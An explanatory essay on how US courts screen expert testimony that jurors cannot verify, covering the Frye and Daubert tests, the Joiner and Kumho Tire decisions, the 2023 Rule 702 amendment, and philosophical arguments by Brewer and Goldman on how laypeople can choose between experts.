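# How courts screen expert testimony that jurors cannot verify

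## Why jurors must decide questions they cannot check

A court allows an expert witness to give opinions because of specialized knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Ordinary witnesses mostly report what they saw or heard. An expert may also tell the jury why a bridge fell down or whether a chemical causes cancer, even if the expert witnessed none of the events in the case. Many trials depend on such an opinion. In the United States, the decision whether to believe it often falls to jurors, who come from the general population and usually have no training in the subject.

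US law divides the work among the parties, the judge and the jury. The parties choose and pay their own experts and decide what to ask them. The party offering a piece of evidence, its proponent, must show that it is admissible, meaning that the jury may hear it. The judge decides admissibility, and for expert evidence also has a duty of gatekeeping, which means keeping unreliable testimony from the jury. Depending on the court, the judge asks either whether the relevant scientific field generally accepts the method (the Frye test) or whether the data, the method and its application are sound (the test of Daubert and Federal Rule of Evidence 702). The jurors decide the evidence's weight, which is how much it counts once they have heard it. They may accept all, part or none of an expert's opinion, and they need not give reasons.

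### One opinion, from hiring to verdict

*Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review of jury research, opens with the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup. The plaintiffs claim that Roundup gave them non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and that its maker, Monsanto, knew of the risk and failed to warn them. A plaintiff's lawyer in such a case might need a scientist to testify that Roundup caused the client's illness.

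A lawyer can talk to several scientists and hire the one whose opinion helps the case. The jury usually never hears about the others. At this stage only the expert and the lawyer can catch a mistake, and the lawyer has a motive to catch only mistakes the other side would expose.

In a federal civil case the expert then normally writes a report that sets out the opinion and its basis, and Monsanto's lawyers may question the expert under oath before the trial. Their own scientists can read the report line by line. This is probably the best chance anyone gets, because these readers have the knowledge, the time and a reason to look. (Defendants in criminal cases rarely get to question the prosecution's expert before trial.)

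The judge can exclude an expert's opinion but usually examines it only if the opposing side asks. Lawyers sometimes choose not to ask, for instance because they expect to lose the motion and irritate the judge. Jurors may therefore hear an opinion whose method no judge has examined, and they would be wrong to treat its admission as proof that a judge has found the method reliable.

At trial the opposing lawyer can cross-examine the expert and call another expert in reply. Finding an error in the testimony is no longer enough, because the lawyer must also make the jurors understand it. Jurors may not do their own research. Their verdict typically states only who won and how much money is due, so it doesn't show whether they misread a study or trusted the wrong scientist. An appeal court will mostly consider whether the judge should have admitted the testimony, and seldom whether the jurors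 were right to believe it.

Some juries in Roundup cases have found for the plaintiff and others for Monsanto. After one of the plaintiffs' victories, the trial judge wrote that there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate. Plaintiffs differ in how much of the product they used and in their medical histories, so the split does not prove that any jury was wrong, but nobody can tell from the verdicts whether one was.

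### Hand's problem

In *Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony* (1901), Learned Hand, later a prominent American federal judge, asked how jurors could judge between two statements that both rest on experience foreign to their own, when experts are called because jurors are "incompetent for such a task". Hans and Saks (2018) note in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that the common law allowed experts to testify only to matters beyond the average juror. Jurors therefore become less able to assess an expert's answer as the question moves further beyond their knowledge, even though this makes the question more suitable for expert testimony.

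Saks (2023) calls the reply lawyers often give, that jurors are good at judging credibility, more of an illusion than a solution. Two honest experts can disagree, and jurors must then decide whose account is more accurate and complete, which is a question about the subject. He adds that judges are in the same position, since they must separate sound from unsound testimony without specialized knowledge.

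Moving the decision from jurors to judges would help only to a limited extent, because few judges have a scientific background either. Hans cites a study by Christa Laser, which found that only 7.35% of US federal judges had majored in science or technology. She also reports the classic comparison by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel (1966), who asked judges presiding over jury trials how they would have decided the same case. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. This is decent evidence that juries are not erratic, but weaker evidence that they get the science right, because a judge and a jury who both lack the knowledge can agree on the wrong expert.

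There are also reasons for keeping juries that have little to do with knowledge. Allen (2015), in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems*, criticizes philosophers for treating expert evidence as a purely epistemological topic, when the law of evidence also has to organize trials, serve social aims and work as a part of government. This seems right as an explanation of why the system looks as it does, though it may not comfort a litigant who loses because the jurors believed the wrong scientist.

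### Teaching the jurors, or asking them to defer

Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller gave the basic choice its usual name in their 1993 paper *The Common Law Theory of Experts: Deference or Education?* An expert can educate the jurors, explaining the subject until they follow the reasoning and draw the conclusion themselves. Or the jurors can defer, accepting the conclusion because a person who knows the subject holds it. For example, a statistician educates a jury by teaching them what a confidence interval is and then showing them the data, but asks for deference by just announcing that the result is significant. Most expert testimony combines education with requests for deference.

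Educating jurors fits their official role much better than having them defer to an expert, since jurors who defer have in effect passed their decision to a witness. The obvious objection is that teaching can take too long. Allen (1994), in *Expertise and the Daubert Decision*, concedes that in some cases jurors would literally have to go to school, perhaps for months, but he finds it hard to think of cases in which teaching would be impossible. He also points to an inconsistency. Some disputes with no science in them also take months to explain, and courts insist that the parties explain them. Nobody suggests that jurors should just take an insider's word for how a complicated business deal worked. Allen asks why the rule should be relaxed when the difficult material is scientific.

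Whether jurors can judge expert evidence for themselves depends partly on how much they have to learn. Hans retells a trade secrets case, first described by the legal sociologist Richard Lempert, in which the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. With one exception, their preferred verdicts still struck Lempert as sensible, because a fair outcome did not depend on understanding the chemistry as a scientist would. Educating jurors looks feasible in cases like that, but much less so where the whole dispute is whether a statistical method was valid. In those cases, the pressure to defer to experts is strong. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng openly accepts deference and would have jurors ask only what the scientific community believes.

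Deference has a difficulty of its own, though. When two experts contradict each other, the jurors cannot defer to both.

### Brewer's argument

Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, gives the most detailed argument that jurors cannot solve this problem. He begins with a thought experiment in which two groups of mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and neither can persuade the other. Someone proposes that a dozen people who are not mathematicians hear both groups and decide. Hardly anyone who wanted the truth would choose that procedure, and Brewer thinks that courts use one disturbingly close to it.

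1. A verdict that rests on a scientific fact is legitimate only if the people who found the fact had a non-arbitrary way of finding it. A coin toss is right half the time and would still be unacceptable. Brewer calls this requirement intellectual due process.
2. In litigation, jurors almost always hear scientists who contradict one another.
3. Choosing between those scientists on the merits takes an understanding of the aims and methods of science, which jurors generally lack.
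4. Jurors therefore choose by outward signs, such as credentials, reputation and demeanor, and these signs cannot justify the choice.
5. So where the competing experts are sincere and have roughly equal credentials, the choice is arbitrary, and on average no better than tossing a coin.
6. A verdict that depends on an arbitrary choice is unjustified in law too, even if it happens to be correct.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, and Brewer goes through the alternatives. Jurors could second-guess the science directly, but they lack the knowledge. They could apply general rules of good reasoning. This works when a witness flatly contradicts himself, but only a small share of scientific errors are so visible. A misused statistical test does not look like a contradiction to someone who has never used one. Jurors could also judge a witness's demeanor, but it has no particular connection with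 being right. Credentials are better, but they raise two problems. The first is a regress, because a juror who cannot recognize an expert cannot recognize the people entitled to certify one, or the people who certify them. The second is that both sides' credentials are often about equal, in which case they cannot settle the disagreement. Brewer proposes that the same person have both the legal authority to decide and a basic competence in scientific analysis, which would require a very different factfinder from today's jury.

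The conclusion in step 5 applies only to evenly matched experts. If one witness is plainly better qualified, jurors have some basis for choosing between the two. But lawyers have good reason to match the other side's expert, so a party that learns its opponent has hired a professor will hire one too.

### What a novice can go on

Three years later, the philosopher Goldman (2001) took up the same problem in *Experts* and was a little more hopeful. His central point is that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but may have other reasons for thinking that one expert's grounds are better than the other's. He lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

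Arguments are the only item on the list that would normally take technical knowledge to judge. Goldman calls many of an expert's statements esoteric, meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether they are true. But an outsider can sometimes follow how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never answers back, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more, even to a listener who cannot judge any of the answers. Goldman also considers speed and fluency but trusts them far less, since a well-coached witness can have both without knowing more. A trial also distorts the debate, because witnesses answer lawyers' questions and seldom argue with each other.

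Counting the experts on each side takes no technical knowledge at all, but the count may be worthless. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let H be the disputed claim, X the fact that a first expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert does. How far X should move a listener depends on the ratio

P(X | H) / P(X | not H),

that is, how likely the first expert is to believe the claim if it is true, divided by how likely if it is false. The second expert multiplies this by

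P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

Suppose the first expert would believe the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so that the expert's belief favors the claim by a ratio of 4 to 1. If a second expert who is equally accurate and works independently agrees, the ratio rises to 16 to 1. But if the second expert follows the first nine times in ten, whether the first is right or wrong, their agreement multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.9, which is 1. That expert adds nothing, and neither would fifty more of the same kind. Jurors need to know whether the experts reached their views independently, which is much harder to see than the number of witnesses.

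The same arithmetic applies to hired experts in general. If a party with enough money can find a qualified expert to support its claim whether or not the claim is true, finding one should barely affect whether jurors believe the claim. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 1858, when it remarked in *Winans v. New York & Erie Railroad* that "opposite opinions of persons professing to be experts may be obtained to any amount".

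Jurors can also understand credentials without training. Credentials are harder to invent than fluency because the other side can check a degree, but a party can hire a witness who has them. Goldman's answer to Brewer's regress is that if outsiders can confirm that some experts get results, and those experts train and certify others, that confirmation also gives some support to the certificates. He has no comparable answer for when both witnesses hold the same certificates.

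An expert's interests may be the easiest evidence for a juror to use, because anyone can understand a fee. To indicate how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the analyses with nonprofit funding and 5% of those with drug company funding. Some of that gap could come from companies choosing to fund analyses of their more promising drugs. At trial, though, both experts are usually paid, so their fees don't help a juror choose between them. A bias common to a whole discipline is worse, since every witness from the field shares it and none has a reason to mention it.

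Goldman considers track records perhaps the best source. Anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, which people in the street will be able to check on the day. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. A long public record is also the hardest thing on the list to fake. But Goldman admits that a juror has no opportunity to collect one, and many questions that reach a court can never be checked this way. For example, no later event will show whether Roundup caused one particular man's lymphoma. An expert has a record on such questions only if somebody has tested the expert, or the method, on other cases where the answer is known, and that record helps the jurors only if a party or the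 judge presents it to them.

Goldman's list therefore weakens step 4 of Brewer's argument without removing it. Jurors can be justified in preferring one expert when the experts differ in some visible way that is connected with being right. When the experts do not differ, or differ only in polish, Brewer's conclusion mostly holds. Neither philosopher settles how often each situation occurs in real cases, which is an empirical question.

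The burden of proof gives jurors an alternative to the coin toss. In a civil trial the plaintiff normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so jurors who cannot choose between the two experts should find for the defendant. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so an unresolved conflict over a crucial piece of science should lead to an acquittal. This makes the outcome less arbitrary than Brewer suggests, since a rule known in advance decides the tie. But the rule does not bring the verdict closer to the scientific truth, and it gives the side without the burden a reason to hire an expert just to leave the jurors unsure.

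## The two tests a judge applies before the jury hears an expert

Jurors choose between two experts only if the judge has let both testify. To decide whether to admit an expert, some state courts use the Frye test of general acceptance, while federal courts and most states use the reliability test of Daubert and Rule 702. The reliability test came seventy years later and is easiest to understand as a response to the weaknesses of the general acceptance test.

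### Frye and the blood-pressure test

In 1922 a jury in Washington, D.C., convicted James Alphonso Frye of second-degree murder. Frye had confessed and then retracted his confession, as *Frye's Backstory* (2014) recounts in full. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear from William Moulton Marston, a psychologist who believed he could detect lies from systolic blood pressure, the pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts. Marston theorized that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes an effort that raises blood pressure. He had tested Frye and thought him truthful. The trial judge refused to admit the testimony or let Marston repeat the test in front of the jury.

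The D.C. Circuit rejected Frye's appeal in a very short opinion, *Frye v. United States* (1923), and upheld the exclusion. The judges held that the method behind an expert's opinion must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". They took the field for Marston's test to be physiology and psychology, and found that the test was not yet generally accepted there.

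The judges never decided whether the test worked. Their rule is attractive mainly because a judge with no scientific training can ask what scientists think of a method instead of evaluating it.

### Whose acceptance, and how much

To apply the rule, a judge must first decide whose acceptance counts, and this choice can determine whether the testimony is admitted. Marston's test failed because the court defined the field as physiologists and psychologists. If the court had defined it as people who give deception tests for a living, the test would probably have passed once there were enough of them.

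Courts also differ on how much agreement among scientists they require, though none requires unanimity. California judges look for a consensus among a typical cross-section of qualified scientists, while in Washington state a significant dispute among qualified scientists is enough to exclude a method. Simply counting supporters and critics would be a poor guide, because a few critics who have tested a method should carry more weight than many supporters who have never examined it.

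The proponent normally proves acceptance with testimony from scientists, published articles and earlier court rulings. In *People v. Kelly* (1976), California prosecutors relied on one police officer to prove that scientists accepted voiceprint analysis, which uses pictures of sound to identify a speaker. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because the officer had built his career on the technique and the court doubted that he could report fairly on what other scientists thought of it. The court also allowed later trial judges to rely on a published appellate ruling that a technique is accepted, until somebody shows that scientific opinion has changed. This saves repetition, but if the appellate court was wrong, the mistake may last for years.

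Among the large states, California, New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Washington still use the general acceptance test, known as Frye, though not all in the same way. Illinois limits it to novel methods. California applies it to new scientific techniques, but since *Sargon* (2012) its judges must also check whether an expert's material and reasoning support the opinion. In practice, they now do much of what a federal judge does. Florida replaced Frye with the federal approach in 2019.

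### What general acceptance gets wrong

General acceptance takes time, so the Frye test can exclude sound new methods. Suppose a laboratory develops a blood test for a poison, tries it on 1,000 samples whose contents the chemists already know, and gets five wrong. This is good evidence that the blood test works, and better than the evidence behind many methods in daily use. But if no other laboratory has tried it, it is not yet generally accepted, and a judge who applies Frye strictly has to exclude it. This hurts whichever party needs the evidence now, who may be a defendant facing prison.

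The test can also admit a method that only its own practitioners endorse. The people who have studied bite marks most closely may be those who identify them for a living, and a judge can easily take them to be the whole field. They trained one another and their income depends on the method, so their number adds little support for it, as with Goldman's experts who follow each other's views. The Supreme Court gave the example of astrology, whose principles astrologers generally accept, and the notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) repeat it.

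A judge can guard against practitioners endorsing their own method by defining the field broadly, so that the views of statisticians and anatomists count when the method is bite mark analysis. But a broad field takes longer to accept any method, so sound new ones are harder to admit. Under Frye, a judge has no good way to avoid this tradeoff, because the judge never asks directly how often the method gives the right answer.

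### Daubert: the judge looks at the method

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious limb defects. Their mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, and the families sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on test-tube and animal studies, on the drug's chemical resemblance to substances suspected of causing birth defects, and on a new analysis of data from the published human studies. That analysis had not been published or peer reviewed. The lower courts excluded the families' evidence under the general acceptance test.

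In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that *Frye* no longer governed federal trials, because Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, did not require an expert's methods to be generally accepted. But the justices also held that the trial judge must act as a gatekeeper and make sure that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. A judge may therefore admit an expert whose method is new and unpopular, or exclude one whose method is orthodox.

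The justices suggested several factors for judges to consider. If an examiner claims to be able to tell whether the same person wrote two signatures, the judge would ask whether anyone has tested this claim, for instance by giving examiners pairs of signatures whose writers the researchers know. Such a test also gives an error rate, which can change a lot depending on whether the researchers count "inconclusive" as an answer. The judge would also ask whether examiners follow written standards for declaring a match or go by feel. Peer review and publication matter too, because they give other researchers a chance to find mistakes, though a reviewer normally reads a study without repeating it. General acceptance remains a factor as well.

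Testing seems the most important of these factors because it bears directly on whether the examiner gets the right answer, while peer review and acceptance mostly suggest that somebody else has probably checked. But the justices did not rank the factors or require all of them, so two judges can apply Daubert faithfully and give the most weight to different factors.

Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that Frye no longer applied, but he feared that judges would have to become amateur scientists. He admitted that he did not know what it meant to call a theory falsifiable (able to be disproved by evidence). Researchers have since tried to measure whether judges in general understand the factors.

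In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the new test to the families' evidence and again excluded it. The judges objected that they had been given only the experts' "qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability", a passage that the drafters of Rule 702 later quoted.

### Joiner: the gap between data and opinion

An expert can use a respectable method and still draw a conclusion that the data do not support. The justices had written in *Daubert* that judges should evaluate an expert's principles and methodology, not the conclusions, but they had to reconsider this in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997).

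Robert Joiner worked as an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia. From 1973 he often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers, and some of it splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city found PCBs, a group of hazardous industrial chemicals, in some of the transformers. In 1991 doctors told Joiner that he had small-cell lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years, both his parents had smoked, and there was lung cancer in his family. He claimed that the PCBs had "promoted" his cancer, and that without them it would have developed many years later, if at all.

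His experts cited two kinds of evidence. In the animal studies, researchers had injected massive doses of concentrated PCBs into infant mice, which then developed a different type of cancer from Joiner's. One of the experts admitted that no study had shown PCBs causing cancer in any other species. There were also four studies of people, and as the Supreme Court described them, each had a problem:

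- In an Italian factory that used PCBs, more former workers than expected had died of lung cancer, but the researchers saw no grounds for linking the deaths to the exposure.
- At a Monsanto plant that made PCBs, the increase in lung cancer deaths was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it.
- Norwegian cable workers had a significant increase, but they had worked with mineral oil, and the study did not mention PCBs.
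- A group of patients in Japan also had a significant increase, but they had eaten rice oil contaminated with several toxic substances.

The trial judge excluded the experts, which ended the PCB claim. An appeals court reversed, reasoning that rulings to exclude experts called for particularly strict review and that the jury should decide which of the competing opinions was correct. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. It held that an appeals court may overturn a ruling only for abuse of discretion, whether the ruling admits or excludes an expert. It also held that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another". A judge may find too great an "analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, and need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word.

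Letting judges ask whether an expert's conclusion follows from the method closes a loophole, because almost any opinion can claim a respectable method. But it also brings judges much closer to deciding the scientific question themselves. Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, pointed out that Joiner's experts had relied on the work of at least thirteen researchers, that the trial judge had discussed only six of the studies, and that only one was in the court record. He doubted that anyone could fairly judge the experts' reasoning from so little. His objection gains force because scientists often reach a conclusion from many studies, none of which would be enough alone. Finding a flaw in each study does not show that they are worthless together. The majority said the studies fell short "whether individually or in combination", but it analyzed them almost entirely one at a time.

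### Kumho Tire: experts who rely on experience

Most experts at trial are people such as engineers, appraisers, accountants and police officers, not scientists in the usual sense. In *Kumho Tire Co. Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended judges' gatekeeping role to all of them.

A tire on Patrick Carmichael's vehicle blew out and the vehicle overturned, killing one passenger and injuring the others. The survivors blamed a defect in the tire and relied heavily on Dennis Carlson, a tire failure analyst. Carlson checked tires for four physical signs that the owner had overloaded or underinflated them. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tire was defective. Carmichael's tire was old, bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. Carlson found faint versions of some of the signs, but he discounted them and blamed a defect. According to the Los Angeles Times'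 *Supreme Court Raises Bar on Trial Experts*, he examined the tire itself only briefly, an hour before giving his deposition (testimony under oath before trial).

The trial judge excluded Carlson's testimony. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that Daubert covered only scientific testimony and that Carlson was drawing on experience. The Supreme Court restored the exclusion. If experience exempted a witness from screening, the least scientific experts would be the easiest to admit, and lawyers would soon describe their experts as experienced rather than scientific.

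The justices accepted that experience can be a good basis for an opinion. They gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff. A judge might check the tester's methods by asking whether others in the trade would accept them. An expert must also be as rigorous in court as in ordinary professional work. The justices asked whether Carlson could reliably reach his conclusion about this particular tire, not whether inspecting tires by eye can ever reveal a defect. He could not even tell within tens of thousands of miles how far the tire had traveled.

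The three decisions are often taught together, and Berger's *The Supreme Court's Trilogy on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* introduced them to judges as a trilogy.

### The four requirements of Rule 702

In 2000 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules wrote the trilogy into Rule 702, and it amended the rule again in 2011 (for style only) and in 2023. Once the witness qualifies as an expert, the proponent must show the judge that it is more likely than not that

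- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on enough facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

Joiner's experts failed mainly on (b), because their studies could not support what they concluded. Carlson's main problem was (d).

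The committee's notes listed further warning signs, including that the expert formed the opinion for the lawsuit rather than in the course of independent research, or ignored an obvious alternative explanation. The committee also stressed that reliable testimony is not necessarily correct. Two experts who use different accepted methods may contradict each other and both testify, and the judge should not exclude one just because the other seems more persuasive. The committee expected judges to exclude experts only in exceptional cases, and most testimony to be tested through cross-examination and opposing witnesses.

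### A challenge from report to appeal

Suppose a man who worked with a solvent for years develops kidney cancer and sues the manufacturer. His lawyers hire an epidemiologist, a scientist who studies patterns of disease in populations, to testify that the solvent caused the cancer.

In federal court, the epidemiologist must first write a report that gives every opinion she will offer, her reasons and data, her qualifications, her recent testimony in other cases and her pay. The manufacturer's lawyers then take her deposition. They will try to commit her to answers about which studies she relied on, whether she considered that the man smoked, and how she decided which studies to leave out. An expert who says in her deposition that she relied on three studies will find it hard to bring in a fourth later.

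If the opposing lawyers find a weakness, they file a motion to exclude her, usually with a statement from their own expert. The man's lawyers reply, and because they are offering her testimony, they have to show that she meets the four requirements. Some judges decide from the written filings, while others hold a hearing and question the experts themselves. According to the committee's notes, one federal judge had the experts file a series of written statements explaining their reasoning. In his separate opinion in Joiner, Justice Breyer recommended early conferences and hearings, as well as outside help for the judge, because he thought judges still had to screen testimony even when they lacked expertise.

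The judge can exclude part of an expert's testimony and allow the rest. For example, the judge might let the epidemiologist testify that the solvent can cause kidney cancer, but not that it caused this man's cancer. If that leaves the man with no evidence on an essential point, the judge will normally grant summary judgment, and the manufacturer wins without a trial. Excluding the manufacturer's expert is much less likely to decide the case, since the man would still have to prove his claim.

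The losing side can appeal if it raised the issue with the trial judge. The appeals court then decides only whether the ruling was an abuse of discretion, so it could affirm both a judge who excluded the epidemiologist and another who admitted her on the same report. Even if admitting her was an abuse of discretion, the manufacturer gets a new trial only if the error may have affected the verdict.

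### Why some courts ask for a doubling of risk

In such a case, the parties often disagree most about whether evidence from a population supports a conclusion about one person. An epidemiologist can compare the rate of the disease in people who were exposed to the solvent with the rate in people who were not. The result is usually a relative risk (RR), the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people.

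Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 unexposed workers develop kidney cancer. If the relative risk is 1.5, then 15 in every 10,000 exposed workers do. Ten of those 15 would have fallen ill anyway, so the solvent accounts for the other five, or a third. In general, the share of exposed patients who owe their illness to the exposure is

(RR − 1) / RR.

| Relative risk | Cases per 10,000 exposed | Expected without exposure | Extra cases | Share due to exposure |
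|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 67% |

Nobody can tell which of the 15 workers are the five. If nothing else distinguishes the plaintiff from the other patients, the natural estimate of the chance that the solvent caused his cancer is 33%. The civil burden of proof requires more than 50%, which the formula gives only when the relative risk is above 2. This is why some courts have asked for a doubling of the risk. The Ninth Circuit did so when it excluded the Bendectin experts for the second time, and the Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach in another Bendectin case, *Havner*, in 1997. In *Landrigan* (1992), the New Jersey Supreme Court had treated a relative risk of 2 as one piece of evidence among others rather than as decisive.

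New Jersey has the better view, because the formula holds only under strong assumptions.

The relative risk has to reflect cause and effect. If the exposed workers also smoked more, smoking caused some of the extra cases that the formula attributes to the solvent. A small study may also, by chance, report a relative risk of 2.2 when the true figure is 1.2, or the reverse.

The plaintiff also has to resemble the average worker in the study. Suppose half the exposed workers handled the solvent rarely and had a relative risk of 1, while the other half handled it daily and had a relative risk of 3. The relative risk for all exposed workers together would be 2, and the formula would give 50% for everyone. The right figure would be zero for the first half and 67% for the second.

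Evidence about the plaintiff himself can move the number too. Go back to the relative risk of 1.5, with ten background cases and five extra ones. If six of the ten background cases come from a rare inherited condition, and a test shows that the plaintiff doesn't have it, only four background cases are left to compare with the five. His chance rises to five in nine, or 56%, although the relative risk never reached 2. (This assumes that the solvent affects people with and without the condition alike.)

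Finally, the formula ignores harm from getting a disease sooner, because it counts only extra cases. If a chemical brings on a cancer ten years early in people who would have developed it anyway, exposed people have no more cancers over a lifetime than anyone else. The relative risk is then 1 and the formula gives zero, even though the chemical harmed every patient. Joiner's own theory was close to this.

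Some of these problems make the formula too generous to plaintiffs and others make it too harsh, so a relative risk of 2 is a poor fixed cutoff. A careful study that finds a relative risk of 1.5 is reliable evidence, though it may not be enough to win, and a judge who excludes it as unreliable has confused whether the evidence is reliable with whether it is sufficient.

### The habit that the 2023 amendment was meant to end

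Since 2000, the party offering an expert has had to show that the expert has enough data and has applied the method properly. Many judges still admitted experts whose data or application looked doubtful, reasoning that such defects were for the jury to weigh and not grounds for excluding the testimony. Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, explains how this happened. He has been the drafting committee's reporter since 1996, so he knows the history well but is also describing his own work.

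Whether an expert may testify can depend on which standard of proof the judge applies. Suppose the judge in the solvent case thinks there is a 40% chance that the epidemiologist has enough data. Under Rule 104(a), which governs most questions of admissibility, the judge must exclude her testimony because the data must be more likely than not sufficient. Under the looser Rule 104(b), she may testify as long as a reasonable jury could find the data sufficient. Many judges were in effect using 104(b), which left jurors to decide a question they were even less able to answer than the judge.

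Capra thinks Daubert's wording made this easy because judges could find support in it for whichever approach they preferred. Those who preferred to admit experts could quote the passages about the "liberal thrust" of the rules and about cross-examination as the remedy for shaky evidence. The requirement that the proponent show the testimony is more likely than not reliable was in a footnote, and it was not in the text of Rule 104(a).

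The amendment, in force since December 1, 2023, put the requirement into the text of Rule 702. In its note, the committee called the contrary rulings "an incorrect application" of the rules. The committee still left some arguments about weight to the jury, such as an expert's failure to read every study when she has enough data. A judge also doesn't have to examine an expert if nobody objects to her.

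The other change, which concerns overstatement, began with forensic science. In 2016 Eric Lander, co-chair of a presidential science panel's project on forensic evidence, asked Capra to help keep forensic experts from claiming too much. Capra drafted a ban on overstating conclusions. The Justice Department, whose prosecutors rely on forensic experts, opposed it, and committee members worried about endless disputes over words such as "definitely". The compromise was the present wording of requirement (d), which directs the judge to examine the opinion itself. The committee added in its note that forensic experts should not claim complete certainty if their method is subjective, and that judges should get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

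### How each side reads the amendment

Most of the commentary comes from lawyers whose clients have a stake in the amendment. On the defense side, Lasker, Shimada and Proctor (2024) call it a strong step forward and hope it will end "judicial recalcitrance". Lasker had co-written the 2015 article that brought the "goes to weight" rulings to the committee's attention. Mickus (2024), whose practitioner guide *Federal Rule of Evidence 702* is also written from the defense side, co-chairs the Rule 702 committee of Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that argues for corporate defendants. *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules*, from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organization, repeats a complaint about "roulette wheel randomness" in earlier decisions. ALFA International's *The Standards for Admission of Expert Testimony*, written for a network of law firms,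 advises lawyers to tell judges that any presumption in favor of admitting experts conflicts with the rule.

Plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the draft amendment. Capra reports that they thought the threshold too high, and that many said it would overturn a presumption that expert testimony is reliable. He answers that no such presumption existed, and that the comments showed why the amendment was needed. Now that the amendment is in force, plaintiffs' lawyers have a reason to call it minor. *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*, by DiCello Levitt, a firm that represents plaintiffs, points out that little of the text has changed.

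The defense reading is right about the burden of proof. The proponent has to persuade the judge, and a judge who starts from a presumption of admission has misapplied the rule. But plaintiffs can fairly reply that the committee meant to enforce the 2000 standard, not raise it. The committee repeated that an opinion can be reliable without being correct, told judges not to "nitpick", and criticized courts that had demanded "appreciable" help from testimony when the rule asks only for help. So the amendment should change a good deal in courts that routinely held that an expert's reliability "goes to weight" and left it to the jury, and very little in other courts.

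In criminal cases the sides are reversed, because the prosecution usually offers the expert testimony. On the committee, the public defender wanted a stricter rule.

### The appeals courts since 2023

*EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) is the most prominent appellate decision since the amendment. Ten judges of the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, sat together on the case. EcoFactor had sued Google over a patent on smart thermostats. Its damages expert, David Kennedy, testified that three other companies had agreed to pay EcoFactor a certain rate per thermostat, redacted in the published opinion, and that Google should pay the same. Google moved before trial to exclude this testimony. The trial judge refused without giving reasons, and the jury awarded EcoFactor just over $20 million.

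The three companies had paid lump sums. Each license recorded EcoFactor's own belief that the sum reflected the rate, but two also stated that the sum was not based on sales and was not a royalty. Kennedy otherwise relied only on EcoFactor's chief executive, who had never seen the companies' sales figures. Eight judges held that Kennedy lacked sufficient facts or data for his claim that the companies had agreed to the rate, and ordered a new trial on damages.

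Judge Reyna, joined by Judge Stark, thought the majority had simply preferred one version of the facts. He also argued that any error was harmless, because the jurors had heard the same rate from the chief executive without objection and their award seemed to reflect a much lower one. He cited a 2024 decision, *Harris v. FedEx*, in which the Fifth Circuit upheld a finding of liability even though an expert should not have testified, because the other evidence was enough. This argument seems the stronger part of his dissent. The majority replied that it could not be sure the testimony had left the award unaffected. White & Case's *Federal Circuit tightens standard for patent damages experts*, a law firm's note to clients, concludes that almost any such error by a damages expert will now mean a new trial.

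EcoFactor is less informative about the amendment than its date suggests. The majority applied the earlier text because the trial judge had ruled before 2023, and it said in a footnote that the amendment had not changed the standard in substance. The expert's error was also easier for judges to find than a technical one, because they regularly read contracts. They could see that the licenses did not support the expert without knowing how thermostats work.

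In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), one of the Roundup cases, a cancer specialist ruled out other causes and concluded that Roundup had caused a man's cancer, but he could not give a reliable basis for ruling out obesity. The trial judge excluded his testimony. The Ninth Circuit affirmed and said that the amended rule contains no presumption in favor of admission, although some of its earlier opinions had suggested one. The same trial judge had let the plaintiff's experts testify in an earlier Roundup case, *Hardeman v. Monsanto*, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed that ruling in 2021.

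## How well judges screen

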